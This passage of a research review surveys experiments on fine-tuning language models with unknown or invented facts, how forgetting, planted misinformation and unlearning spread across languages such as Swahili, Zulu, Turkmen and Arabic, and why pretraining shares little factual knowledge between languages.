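The first term is the usual SFT loss. In the second, $p_j^{\text{teacher}}$ and $p_j$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the model assign to every possible token at position $j$. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and increases as they become more different. The constant $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 0.5, sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

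Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy on held-out known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still fitted 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. Methods that restrict changes to the weights, including LoRA, left accuracy on held-out known facts between 80% and 84%, against 91% with self-distillation. Based on the forgetting law, the reason may be that interference changes the scores of competing answers. The KL penalty acts directly on those changes, while a limit on the weights restricts harmful and harmless changes alike. In a separate test with 10,000 name-like places, applying the KL penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but using 76 random tokens did not help.

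Dang and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, KnownPatch, which saves a small number of known facts for the end of training. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples worked less well. The method also helped when the known facts did not cover one of the damaged types, so it does more than remind the model of particular kinds of fact.

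Kaplan and colleagues also tried both of their remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the English instruction set that developers have translated into many languages. A separate model found the factual content of the examples, and the researchers tested Qwen on 229 held-out known facts. They also measured how often another language model preferred Qwen's responses on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions:

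| Training | Held-out known facts correct (%) | Responses preferred on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 38.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | 52.3 |
| Attention only | 86.0 | 47.2 |

Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 86.9% after three epochs of ordinary SFT, then fell 7.4 points, or about 17 questions. It ended only 2.6 points below the model before SFT. Unknown facts therefore do harm in ordinary instruction data too, but less than in training sets where half the facts are unknown.

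### What each explanation predicts for Swahili

All these experiments took place within one language. Suppose now that a developer fine-tunes a model in Swahili on facts that it does not know in Swahili, and then tests it on held-out known facts in Swahili and in English. The explanations lead to different predictions, which nobody appears to have tested with facts sorted by language:

| Explanation | Test in Swahili | Test in English |
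|---|---|---|
| Copied behaviour | More guessing on all subjects | More guessing here too, unless the model learns to guess only in Swahili |
| Limited capacity | Losses that grow with the number of new facts | Similar losses |
| Interference | The largest losses, especially for subjects like those in the training data | Losses that depend on how much the two languages share representations |

Copied behaviour should be easiest to see in questions that the model used to decline. If a model trained only on Swahili answers stopped declining English questions, the habit of answering instead of declining would have transferred to English. That would increase hallucination in English even if the model still answered correctly every English question it got right before.

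If the interference explanation is right, Swahili answers should be especially easy to disrupt. For many facts, a model's answer probably has a smaller margin over the alternatives in Swahili than in English, so a smaller disturbance is enough to change it.

The losses in English would depend on alignment, the degree to which a model represents the same content similarly in two languages. Better alignment helps a model use its English knowledge in another language, but it also gives new facts in that language more overlap with English ones. Take an invented case with 1,000 new facts in a well-aligned language, whose keys overlap with those of old English facts by 0.4 on average, and 4,000 new facts in a poorly aligned language, with an overlap of 0.1. If the overlaps are all equal to these averages, then

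$$S_h = 1{,}000 \times 0.4^2 = 160 \quad\text{and}\quad S_h = 4{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 40.$$

The law predicts that fine-tuning on the well-aligned language will cause more forgetting in English, even though that language contributes a quarter as many new facts. The poorly aligned language would need 16,000 new facts to cause the same amount of forgetting.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured a related kind of overlap. They edited the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to change facts in English, then calculated what share of each change would reach the same fact in another language. The share peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. By analogy, fine-tuning in German would put English facts at more risk than fine-tuning in Hindi. The analogy is limited because they studied editing instead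 of fine-tuning, and because they measured overlap between two versions of the same fact, while interference depends on overlap between different facts.

Research on unlearning, the deliberate removal of facts from a model, shows that losses can cross languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that removing facts in one language often partly removed them in others. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), removing a component that the languages shared made facts disappear across languages, while removing a component specific to one language made them disappear mostly in that language. Neither result shows how much damage ordinary fine-tuning would do.

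Dang and colleagues' results give a reason to expect less damage in English. They trained a model on unknown facts with one kind of question, then tested it on other versions of that question. Performance fell by 18.8% when the wording and meaning stayed close to the original, by 16.6% when the wording was similar but the meaning differed (as when "odd number" became "even number"), and by only 6.7% when the meaning stayed the same but most of the words changed. A Swahili question shares few words with its English translation, so translated examples might mainly damage answers to other Swahili questions with the same wording. Names like "Ras Mbuni" are an exception because they are spelled the same in both languages. Tamil has its own script, so the tokens would usually differ from the English ones, even for names.

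After Swahili training, a model might answer a question wrongly in English but still retain the fact. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models quickly stopped using the other rules in their output but could still interpret them until much later in training. The researchers saw a similar delay in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. Neither experiment involved teaching unknown facts, but the results suggest that Swahili training could suppress English answers long before it erased the knowledge behind them.

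The effect of training on English-only facts is harder to predict. Under the forgetting law, a training step is small when the model already gives the target answer a high probability. A model that never answers 1884 to the Swahili question about the Ras Mbuni lighthouse gives that answer a low probability, so training would begin with nearly full-sized steps, as it would for a fact the model did not know in either language. The same reasoning may explain why fitting WeaklyKnown facts harmed PaLM 2. But if training in Swahili soon led the model to use what it knew in English, the probability of 1884 would rise quickly, the steps would shrink, and the total disturbance would be smaller.

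Zucchet and colleagues provide some evidence for this more hopeful possibility. They fine-tuned a model on facts about 120,000 people who had appeared only rarely in its pretraining data. Its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the rapid loss of other knowledge that fine-tuning on new people had caused. English-only facts might behave similarly, since they were also in the model's pretraining data. This depends on whether the Swahili question leads to the same key as the English one, because otherwise the model would have to store the fact again.

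Attention-only training could help tell these cases apart. In English, it let Qwen fit only 1% of the unknown facts, so this kind of training seems unable to store new facts. If it let a model fit many Swahili facts that the model knew only in English, but few that it knew in neither language, the model would probably be retrieving answers it had already stored.

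## Teaching a model invented facts in one language and asking in another

In the English question-answering experiments, unknown facts harmed the model as it fitted them. If a model is trained on new facts in Swahili, the harm in Swahili should therefore depend partly on how fast it fits them, and any harm in English should depend partly on how far the effects of the training spread. Invented facts help researchers study both, because no model can have learned them in pretraining in any language.

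Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, taught two models the same invented facts in 17 languages. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 100 short questions and answers about a fictional future, such as "How do individuals track their health in 2048?", with the answer "Genetic analytics", and Google Translate to translate them into the other 16 languages. They called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Seven of the languages were low-resource: Tamil, Mongolian, Welsh, Swahili, Zulu, Turkmen and Scottish Gaelic. Swahili, for example, made up less than 0.01% of the collection. The ten high-resource languages ranged from English, at 43.4%, to Danish, at 0.46%.

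The two models were GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's paid service, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained with LoRA. Before training, the models gave the target answer less than 1% of the time on average and no more than 2% of the time in any language. The facts and training settings were the same in every language.

### Learning speed

GPT-4o-mini reached about 80% accuracy after three epochs in the high-resource languages and after eight in the low-resource ones. With more training, its accuracy passed 90% in the high-resource languages and levelled off at around 80% in the others. Llama also learned faster in the high-resource languages.

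Wang and colleagues published a longer version of the study in the journal *PNAS* in December 2025. According to its code repository (Microsoft's *Linguistic Inequalities in New Knowledge Learning*), this version adds Thai, Hindi and a set of real medical facts that were new to the models. The models again had more difficulty learning in the lower-resource languages. According to the repository, the two main factors are a language's share of the pretraining data and the quality of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

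The tokenizer matters because a model has to get every token of an answer right, and tokenizers often break words in low-resource languages into many small pieces. Suppose a partly trained model gives each token of the target answer a probability of 0.9. If the answer has two tokens in English, the model produces it with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the translation has eight tokens, the probability is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$.

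The difference between three epochs and eight may overstate the difference in fitting speed. Wang and colleagues tested the models on reworded training questions, so that memorizing the wording would not be enough. A model could fit a Zulu example quickly and still fail the test because it handles reworded Zulu badly. Translation quality also varied a little. When the researchers translated the examples back into English, the Zulu ones were the least similar to the originals, although an automatic check found that the topics and answers matched in every language.

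Some of the early progress may also have come from learning what kind of answer was expected. Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave none of the 100 target answers in English, even though the target for the global language in 2030 was "English" and the target for the main energy source in 2040 was "Solar". A model can probably guess answers like these once it has learned to reply in a word or two instead of, for example, explaining that the future is unknown.

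### Asking in another language

After 12 epochs of training in English, GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of the questions correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu. It could therefore recall at least 78 of the 100 facts in English but not in Zulu. A translated training set contains facts of this kind by accident, and fine-tuning had produced them under controlled conditions.

Facts passed more easily among Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, which are closely related, and more easily into high-resource languages than into low-resource ones. Both models did better when the researchers put the new facts in the prompt instead of training on them. According to the repository for the longer version, transfer between two languages can largely be predicted from how related they are, how much pretraining data each has and how their tokens overlap. Its statistical models predicted transfer scores with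 an average error of less than 5 percentage points. Peking University Shenzhen Graduate School's *Assistant Professor Zhaoya Gong Publishes in PNAS* (2025) reports that new knowledge spread more easily between languages that shared more of the network's neurons. If the interference explanation is right, damage would also spread most easily between these languages.

Even the 19% for Zulu may overstate how well the facts transferred, because 24 of the 100 target answers are years, which a model can write in digits without translating anything. Nine of those years are 2040, so a model that had learned only to answer "2040" to every question beginning with "when" would get several right in any language. Wang and colleagues do not report results for the years separately.

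Harder questions give a different picture of transfer. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They translated it from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on one language at a time and then asked about some of the authors in all five. A separate language model scored whether each answer had the same meaning as the correct one:

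| Taught in | Asked in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Chinese | 8 | 82 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| German | 16 | 12 | 90 | 16 | 7 |
| Russian | 12 | 13 | 5 | 95 | 7 |
| Turkish | 11 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 99 |

Qwen learned the facts well in every language, but no score in a different language was higher than 16, even between English and German.

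### When two languages disagree

Wang and colleagues also taught the models different answers to the same question in a high-resource language and a low-resource one. For example, the English answer to the question about tracking health in 2048 was still "Genetic analytics", while the answer in the low-resource language was "Wearable health monitors". They then asked the question in other languages. They did this for all 70 pairings of the ten high-resource languages with the seven low-resource ones.

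When the English and Turkmen versions of a fact conflicted, an average of 70.2% of GPT-4o-mini's answers agreed with the English version, and 90% did when the researchers asked in Danish. Across the 70 combinations, agreement with the high-resource language was well above 50%, both after fine-tuning and when the conflicting facts were in the prompt.

The size of this preference is uncertain because some of the "conflicting" answers hardly conflict. For example, a judge comparing meanings might accept either "Augmented reality glasses" or "Augmented reality headsets". After fine-tuning, the preference could also arise because the model learned the English version faster, and therefore better. But learning speed cannot explain why the preference also appeared when both versions were in the prompt.

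The result suggests that using translated training data to correct a fact in a low-resource language may have little effect on answers in other languages if the model has learned a different answer in English. It does not show which answer the model would give in the low-resource language.

### Training on false answers to familiar questions

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested facts that the models already knew, using 50 common-sense questions such as what water turns into in a freezer. GPT-4o-mini answered 100% of them correctly in English and 84% in Turkmen. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a false answer to each question, such as "Steam", and measured how many questions the models still answered correctly.

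After one epoch, GPT-4o-mini still answered about 40% of questions correctly in English but only about 5% in Turkmen. It had lost 60% of its earlier correct answers in English and about 94% in Turkmen. The same weakness appeared when the researchers put false information in the prompt without changing the weights. Accuracy in Zulu fell from about 80% to 40%, while the models still gave mostly correct answers in high-resource languages.

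This fits the forgetting law of Kaplan and colleagues if the model's correct answers have narrower margins in Turkmen than in English.

GPT-4o-mini therefore learned new facts slowly in the low-resource languages, but it lost old ones quickly in at least one of them. If it had not yet learned the false Turkmen answers after one epoch, it must have replaced many of the lost answers with errors it was never taught, which would be the kind of hallucination seen in the English experiments. But words like "steam" may be much easier to learn than invented facts about 2048, and Wang and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, so all the wrong answers could be ones the model was taught. Every training example was also false, which might have taught the model to answer wrongly in general.

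### Fake news in nine languages

Models can also learn falsehoods from ordinary text. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, took summaries of 100 genuine news articles and added a false claim to each. One article described an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, and the fake version added that some of the works contained subliminal messages.

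GPT-4o expanded each real summary into 100 articles and each fake one into 20, making 10,000 real articles and 2,000 fake ones. Lu and Koehn kept the real articles in English and translated the fakes into German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian. They trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B, each on the real articles and on the fakes in either English or one of the other eight languages. They then gave each copy supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 English questions and answers about the real news. The design simulates a case where a developer's filters remove misinformation in English but miss it in other languages.

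The researchers asked each model 100 questions about the planted claims in all nine languages, and GPT-4 counted the answers that contained the claim. A model trained only on the real articles produced almost no such answers.

The models repeated the falsehoods most often when questioned in the language of the fake articles, with a count of at least 60 out of 100 for every model. When the questions were in another language, the count often exceeded 40 if both languages were high-resource, and was typically above 20 if either was low-resource. Falsehoods taught in English spread more widely to other languages than those taught in any other language.

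The paper's figures for Hausa contradict each other. The text reports that the Hausa fakes surfaced 82 times when the questions were in Hausa and at most 11 times in any other language, but also that fakes from every language surfaced at least 20 times in English. It gives no separate count for Hausa fakes in English, so it is unclear whether they spread to English about as much as fakes from the other low-resource languages or much less. This is unfortunate because Hausa is the closest of the nine languages to the case of Swahili.

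Two features of the test make false claims appear to spread between languages more easily than they would in ordinary closed-book question answering. First, the questions assumed that the false claim was true. One asked what controversial discovery had been made about some of the works in the exhibition, which strongly hints at the answer. Second, the models often replied in a different language from the question. When a question about a planted claim was in a high-resource language, 62% of the replies contained English and 30% contained the language of the fake articles. A model asked in French could therefore repeat a false claim without being able to state it in French.

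The count misses other errors. If a model answered the museum question by inventing a scandal about forged paintings, GPT-4 would record only that the planted claim was absent. Lu and Koehn measured how far the planted claims spread, so their figures could stay the same even if the models hallucinated more in other ways.

### Removing the falsehoods

Lu and Koehn next tried to make the models forget the fake news. They wrote new real articles $\mathcal{R}'$ and new fake articles $\mathcal{F}'$ about the same events, then trained each model to minimize

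$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{R}'}[\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{F}'}[\ell(x)],$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the usual training loss on article $x$. Lowering this quantity makes the real articles more probable and the fake ones less probable. The researchers stopped early if the quality of a model's answers about real news fell by more than 20%.

When the original fakes were in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When they were in another language, the result depended on the language of unlearning:

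| Language of unlearning | Asked in English | Asked in the language of the fakes | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% early on, then no further fall | −63% | smaller fall, sometimes a rise |
| Language of the fakes | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| Twenty unrelated choices of language | +30% | – | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half language of the fakes | nearly all gone | nearly all gone | nearly all gone | nearly all gone |

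The percentages are changes in the number of false answers. For the third row, Lu and Koehn translated the unlearning articles into 20 languages they had not used before, including Spanish, Hindi and Lingala. They checked three of these languages, and false answers fell in all three. False answers more than doubled in the low-resource languages they left out.

They suggest that a model answers questions in high-resource languages with knowledge it has transferred across languages, often through English, but answers questions in low-resource languages with knowledge still tied to the original text. That would explain why each single-language method worked where it did. When they asked about the fake articles in a low-resource language, the replies often included the language of those articles, which supports this view.

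Unlearning in the language of the fakes may reduce falsehoods partly by damaging the model's general abilities. Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on a version of Llama 3 tuned to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics and science questions. After same-language unlearning, accuracy dropped from 92% to 67% in English, from 77% to 30% in Chinese and from 30% to 7% in Hausa. A model that can hardly answer questions in Hausa will also repeat fewer falsehoods in Hausa. The combined method left accuracy almost unchanged in all seven languages tested, so its success is harder to explain by general damage. The published version of the study, *Learn and Unlearn* (2025), keeps the main conclusions.

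In later experiments, unlearning in one language also often failed to carry over to others, but researchers disagree about what determines how far it spreads. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya Expanse 8B the TOFU facts in ten languages, then removed the facts about two authors in one language at a time. The effect stayed mostly in that language. They found that similarity of syntax best predicted the spread to other languages, and they argue that the amount of data in each language, which Lu and Koehn emphasize, is not enough to explain the differences. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, unlearning in English lowered Qwen's score by 55 points for facts taught and tested in Turkish and by 41 points in German, but by only 10 points in Russian and not at all in Chinese. Turkish and German use the Latin alphabet, as English does, so script may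 also matter.

Knowledge may still be stored in a model that has stopped giving the answer. Xiang and colleagues recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Google's Gemma 2 9B without further training, by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal signals while it answered.

Some unlearning studies also measure damage to facts the model was supposed to keep, which is closer to the question of hallucination. Farashah and colleagues found that the probability of correct answers about these facts fell most in the language of unlearning. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports the opposite for one method of unlearning in Arabic, after which the model scored 0.596 on these facts in Arabic but averaged only 0.030 in other languages. General language ability can also suffer more in other languages. When Farashah and colleagues measured how well the model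 predicted ordinary text, unlearning in English did the most harm in Indonesian, and unlearning in Korean did the most harm in Japanese.

Unlearning trains a model to stop giving certain answers, while SFT on unknown facts trains it to give new ones, so none of these figures can be used to estimate the damage from Swahili fine-tuning. They do suggest that a developer who tests for damage only in the training language could miss most of it.

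### Slower learning and the timing of harm

If a model fits unknown facts more slowly in Swahili, the harm they do might simply come later. The English regression of Gekhman and colleagues, with its weight of −8.3 for fitted unknown facts, gives a rough idea of the size. Suppose that half of a training set is unknown. After three epochs, a model has fitted 80% of the unknown examples in French but, to pick a number, 40% in Swahili. The predicted losses are

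$$8.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \approx 3.3 \text{ points in French and } 8.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \approx 1.7 \text{ in Swahili.}$$

After eight epochs, the model has also fitted 80% of the unknown examples in Swahili, and the predicted loss there is also 3.3 points. Training for a fixed three epochs would do less harm in Swahili, but this difference would disappear if the developer kept training until Swahili accuracy on the new facts caught up.

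The calculation takes its coefficient and learning speeds from other settings. It also omits the delay between fitting known and unknown examples, which matters more for early stopping. Early stopping relies on this delay, so a Swahili model would need to show it in Swahili. If a model is slow to fit everything in Swahili, including facts it knows, it could fit known and unknown examples over the same period, leaving a developer no good moment to stop. Wang and colleagues used only new facts, so their learning curves can't be used to measure this delay.

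The quick loss of correct answers in Turkmen is another reason not to expect less harm in low-resource languages. A model might fit fewer new facts per epoch in these languages but lose more old ones for each new fact it fits. Neither study shows which effect is larger.

Neither study measured the loss of held-out known facts. The common-sense experiment comes close, but the researchers trained the models on false answers to the same questions they tested. Wang and colleagues could have measured the loss with their existing materials by teaching a model only the 100 invented facts and then asking it the 50 common-sense questions. But 50 very easy questions would probably detect only severe damage, and 100 facts are few compared with the thousands in the English experiments.

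A model that repeats a planted claim about the Museum of Modern Art is reproducing its training data. A reader who believes the claim is misled whether the model learned it or made it up, but the remedies differ. A developer can keep the model from learning planted claims by removing the fake articles. Removing false statements would not prevent the damage in the English experiments, because that damage came from true facts the model didn't know.

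Facts a model knows only in English may also behave differently from facts that are new to it in every language. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned the identifier codes of medical terms. The model learned codes faster if the base model already had some hidden knowledge of them, and the codes with the most hidden knowledge were among the earliest learned, at around epochs 4 to 8. If knowing a fact in English counts as hidden knowledge when the question is in Swahili, a model would fit English-only facts faster than Wang and colleagues' curves suggest.

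Wang and colleagues' trained models would be well suited to testing this. After its English training, GPT-4o-mini could state at least 78 facts in English that it could not state in Zulu. Researchers could train one copy on the Zulu versions of those facts and another on an equal number of newly invented facts in Zulu. They could then compare how fast each copy learned its examples and how many other Zulu questions it began to get wrong. This would show whether training on facts known only in English has different effects from training on facts known in neither language.

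## Models trained from scratch on two languages

When a fine-tuned model can state a new fact in English but not in Zulu, the cause may be that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach facts, or that pretraining left the two languages badly connected. To test whether pretraining itself fails to share facts between languages, researchers have trained models from scratch and controlled how often each fact appeared in each language. In the starkest result, from *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), training on a fact in Arabic gave models almost no help with questions about it in English, and vice versa.

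### What reading a fact in another language is worth

Gaber and colleagues used language models to write 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They expanded each one into 200 to 300 short texts per language, including advertisements, forum replies and news items, and mixed these into ordinary web text during pretraining. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in a language, with the count chosen separately for each language. They assigned 128 facts to each of the 16 combinations, so some facts appeared about 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. They respelled the invented names in each script, so English and Arabic texts about Cultramive shared no tokens for the name.

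After training, each model answered five multiple-choice questions about every fact in each language, with four options per question. The researchers then fitted a straight-line formula to the accuracy in language A:

$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B.$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times a fact appeared in languages A and B, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the gains in accuracy per appearance. The equivalence score compares the two gains:

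$$\text{score}_{B \to A} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}.$$

A score of 100% means that training on a fact in language B helps the model answer questions in language A as much as training on it in language A does, and 0% means it doesn't help at all. Suppose 100 appearances of a fact in English raise accuracy on the English questions by 20 points, while 100 appearances in Arabic raise it by 1 point. The gains per appearance are 0.2 and 0.01 points, so the score is $100 \times 0.01 / 0.2 = 5\%$.

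In the real 360-million-parameter English-Arabic model, 1,000 appearances in English added about 49 points, while 1,000 appearances in Arabic added about 0.3. The Arabic-to-English score was therefore 0.64%, and the average of the two directions was 0.9%. An English-Russian model scored 1.9%. A 7-billion-parameter English-Arabic model scored 5.9%, but it was also trained on about 19 times as much text, so its size may not explain the difference.

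These scores are noisy. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, and Gaber and colleagues warn against reading anything into differences of a few points. The straight line is also a simplification, because accuracy rises steeply over the first few hundred appearances and then levels off. When they fitted a curve of that shape instead, the score was 0.15% for the small English-Arabic model and 0.09% for the large one. By that estimate, 1,000 appearances in Arabic were worth about one or two in English, and the larger model had no advantage. Transfer is tiny by either method, but the researchers prefer the straight line because the curve's parameters are hard to separate from one another.

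The English-Arabic score was still only 1.3% when the invented people had common first and last names, so the rarity of made-up names does not explain the result. The bilingual models did predict English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone. This suggests that something useful transferred between the languages, but apparently very little of it was factual knowledge.

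### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in script, grammar and vocabulary. To find out which of these differences matters, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. The word "river" might be token 500 in one copy and token 66,036 in the other, but the tokenizer split words the same way in both.

The equivalence score was effectively zero, at −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the large one. It was still −0.1% when both copies contained the same web text. A model could therefore learn a fact in English and be unable to use it in a copy of English that differed only in its numbering.

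The researchers next forced the copies together to varying degrees. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. They tied part of each embedding to the embedding of the matching token in the other copy, so that those numbers always stayed equal:

| Part of each embedding tied (%) | Equivalence score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.6 |
| 20 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 82.7 |
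| 90 | 95.8 |
| 100 | 100 (by definition) |

Most of the gain came between 20% and 50%. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that could then change freely, the score was 78.6%. Training had moved these embeddings apart even though the matching tokens meant the same thing.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that longer training did not solve the problem. They trained models of up to about a billion parameters on copies of English, using 131 billion tokens, at least six times the amount usually considered efficient for models of those sizes. The copies still competed for space in the network. With eight copies, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to reach a given accuracy in predicting text. The penalty disappeared when matching tokens started with identical embeddings, so the network could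 share what it learned across copies, but ordinary training did not produce this sharing.

Howe and Wingate also added translation pairs, in which the same passage appeared first in one copy and then in another. The models soon translated almost perfectly. With two copies, however, the pairs did not help the models share what they learned between copies, and clear benefits appeared only with six or more. A real model's ability to translate a Swahili question into English is therefore weak evidence that it can answer the question in Swahili. However, Howe and Wingate measured how well their models predicted text, using passages of only 64 tokens, and did not test individual facts in this experiment.

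### Translating Arabic word by word

If separate tokens are the obstacle, giving Arabic and English the same tokens should help. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent from a large dictionary, keeping the Arabic grammar and word order. The result reads like "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". A program can reverse the substitution, so a user could still read and write ordinary Arabic.

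The equivalence score rose from 0.9% to 12.6% in the small English-Arabic model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the large one. For English and Russian, it rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. The increase depended on the meaning of the shared tokens. Shuffling the dictionary, so that Arabic words became unrelated English ones, lowered the score to 3.0%. When Arabic words were only spelled in Latin letters, the score was −0.3%.

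The copies of English show that separate tokens are enough to keep facts learned in one language separate from those learned in the other, but tokens don't fully explain the separation between real languages. Even after word-by-word translation, training on a fact in the other language helped only about an eighth as much as training on it in the language of the question for Arabic, and less than a quarter as much for Russian. Flaws in the dictionary and differences in grammar may each explain part of the shortfall. Remedies that work on copies of English can also fail on real languages. Mixing words from both languages within a document reached 71.8% on the copies but only 2.2% on English and Arabic.

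Better tokenization alone does not seem to help either. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models of a billion parameters each on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese, or on English together with one of the others. They varied each language's share of the tokenizer's vocabulary. When a language had a larger share, the tokenizer split its words into fewer pieces, and the model represented its sentences more like their English translations. The parts of the network that stored facts also overlapped more between the languages. Yet the effect of adding English to the training data hardly changed. Adding English made French text easier to predict, left German about the same, and made Arabic and Chinese harder to predict.

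This does not contradict Gaber and colleagues, because a tokenizer that splits Arabic well still gives Arabic and English different tokens. But it is a reason to be careful with measurements of alignment, since two languages can look closely aligned inside a network without helping each other much.

### Removing facts from Persian

Invented facts have one disadvantage. The models saw them at most about 1,000 times per language, while web text mentions famous people and places far more often. The experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* used real facts instead. The researchers took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing selected sentences. They then tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. For each fact, the model chose among five possible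 answers, and the wrong ones were deliberately plausible:

| Persian training data | Correct in Persian (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Every sentence naming a tested subject removed | 32.4 |
| Only sentences naming both subject and answer removed | 40.0 |
| Complete | 46.6 |
| A similar amount of unrelated text removed | 47.2 |

The English model reached 26.0% without any training on Persian, so the practical baseline is 26.0% rather than the 20% expected from random guessing. Removing every mention of the subjects left accuracy only about 6 points above this baseline. The last row rules out too little Persian text as the explanation.

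Many of the 500 facts were also unknown to the model in English, and those could not have transferred. Among the facts it answered correctly in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 27.5% for the model that had never been trained on Persian. If 27.5% is the success rate for guessing, the model actually retrieved about

$$\frac{39.9 - 27.5}{100 - 27.5} \approx 17\%$$

of these facts in Persian. This is a rough estimate, since learning Persian may also improve a model's guesses, and a wrong answer can come from unreliable recall as well as from missing knowledge.

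Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in the English data. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, transfer was close to the minimum. For those with 100,000 to 10 million, the model also answered correctly in Persian for 46% to 51% of the facts it knew in English. This helps reconcile the result with the near-zero scores for invented facts, because even if each English mention contributes very little to a Persian answer, a million mentions may contribute enough.

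Removing every sentence about a subject also removes its name, so the model might have failed because it did not recognise "Einstein" in Persian script. To test this, the researchers put the names back in neutral sentences that gave no relevant facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. When the test used questions instead of statements, accuracy was slightly higher with the names restored than after complete removal. Training on the name in Persian does not seem to be enough for the model to connect it to what it learned in English.

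### Why some models do share facts

Much smaller models can transfer facts between languages perfectly under the right conditions. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 2 million parameters on when and where invented people were born and died. Each of their two artificial languages was a set of sentence patterns made of random words. The two languages' patterns shared no words, but names, cities and years looked the same in both.

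After training, the models answered more than 99% of test questions correctly in the language in which they had learned the fact. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data.

The difference appeared early in training. In models that later transferred poorly, sentences in the same language came to have similar representations even when they expressed different facts. In models that transferred well, sentences about the same fact had similar representations in both languages. Blum and colleagues measured this with a unification score:

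$$\text{unification} = \text{average of } \frac{\text{similarity of a fact's versions across languages}}{\text{similarity of its versions within one language}}.$$

If phrasings of a fact have a similarity of 0.9 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the score for that fact is about 0.67. The score's correlation with cross-lingual accuracy was 0.97.

Blum and colleagues argue that a network separates two languages when the language of a sentence is easy to recognise and helps to predict the answer. For example, Spanish text mentions Madrid more often than German text does, so recognising Spanish is a useful shortcut before the network has learned where anyone was born. Transfer improved when they added facts that made each city and year equally common in the two languages, and got worse when they exaggerated the imbalance. Making the languages easier to tell apart, by writing one in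 capitals and the other in lower case for a model that reads single characters, also reduced transfer.

Raising the share of facts that appeared in both languages also improved transfer. A model with 30% of its facts in both languages reached perfect transfer, while one with 8% did not. Training for ten times as long made no difference in some experiments, which suggests that early separation is hard to reverse.

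Even the worst of these models did much better than Gaber and colleagues' models, probably because names and answers had the same tokens in both languages. Sharing tokens also helped in Gaber and colleagues' experiments with copies of English. When the copies shared just the 2% most frequent tokens, which make up half of all running text, the equivalence score rose to 59.9%. But partial sharing helped much less with real languages. The score was 1.6% when the researchers replaced only the Arabic tokens that had a direct English equivalent.

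### Evidence of transfer in larger models

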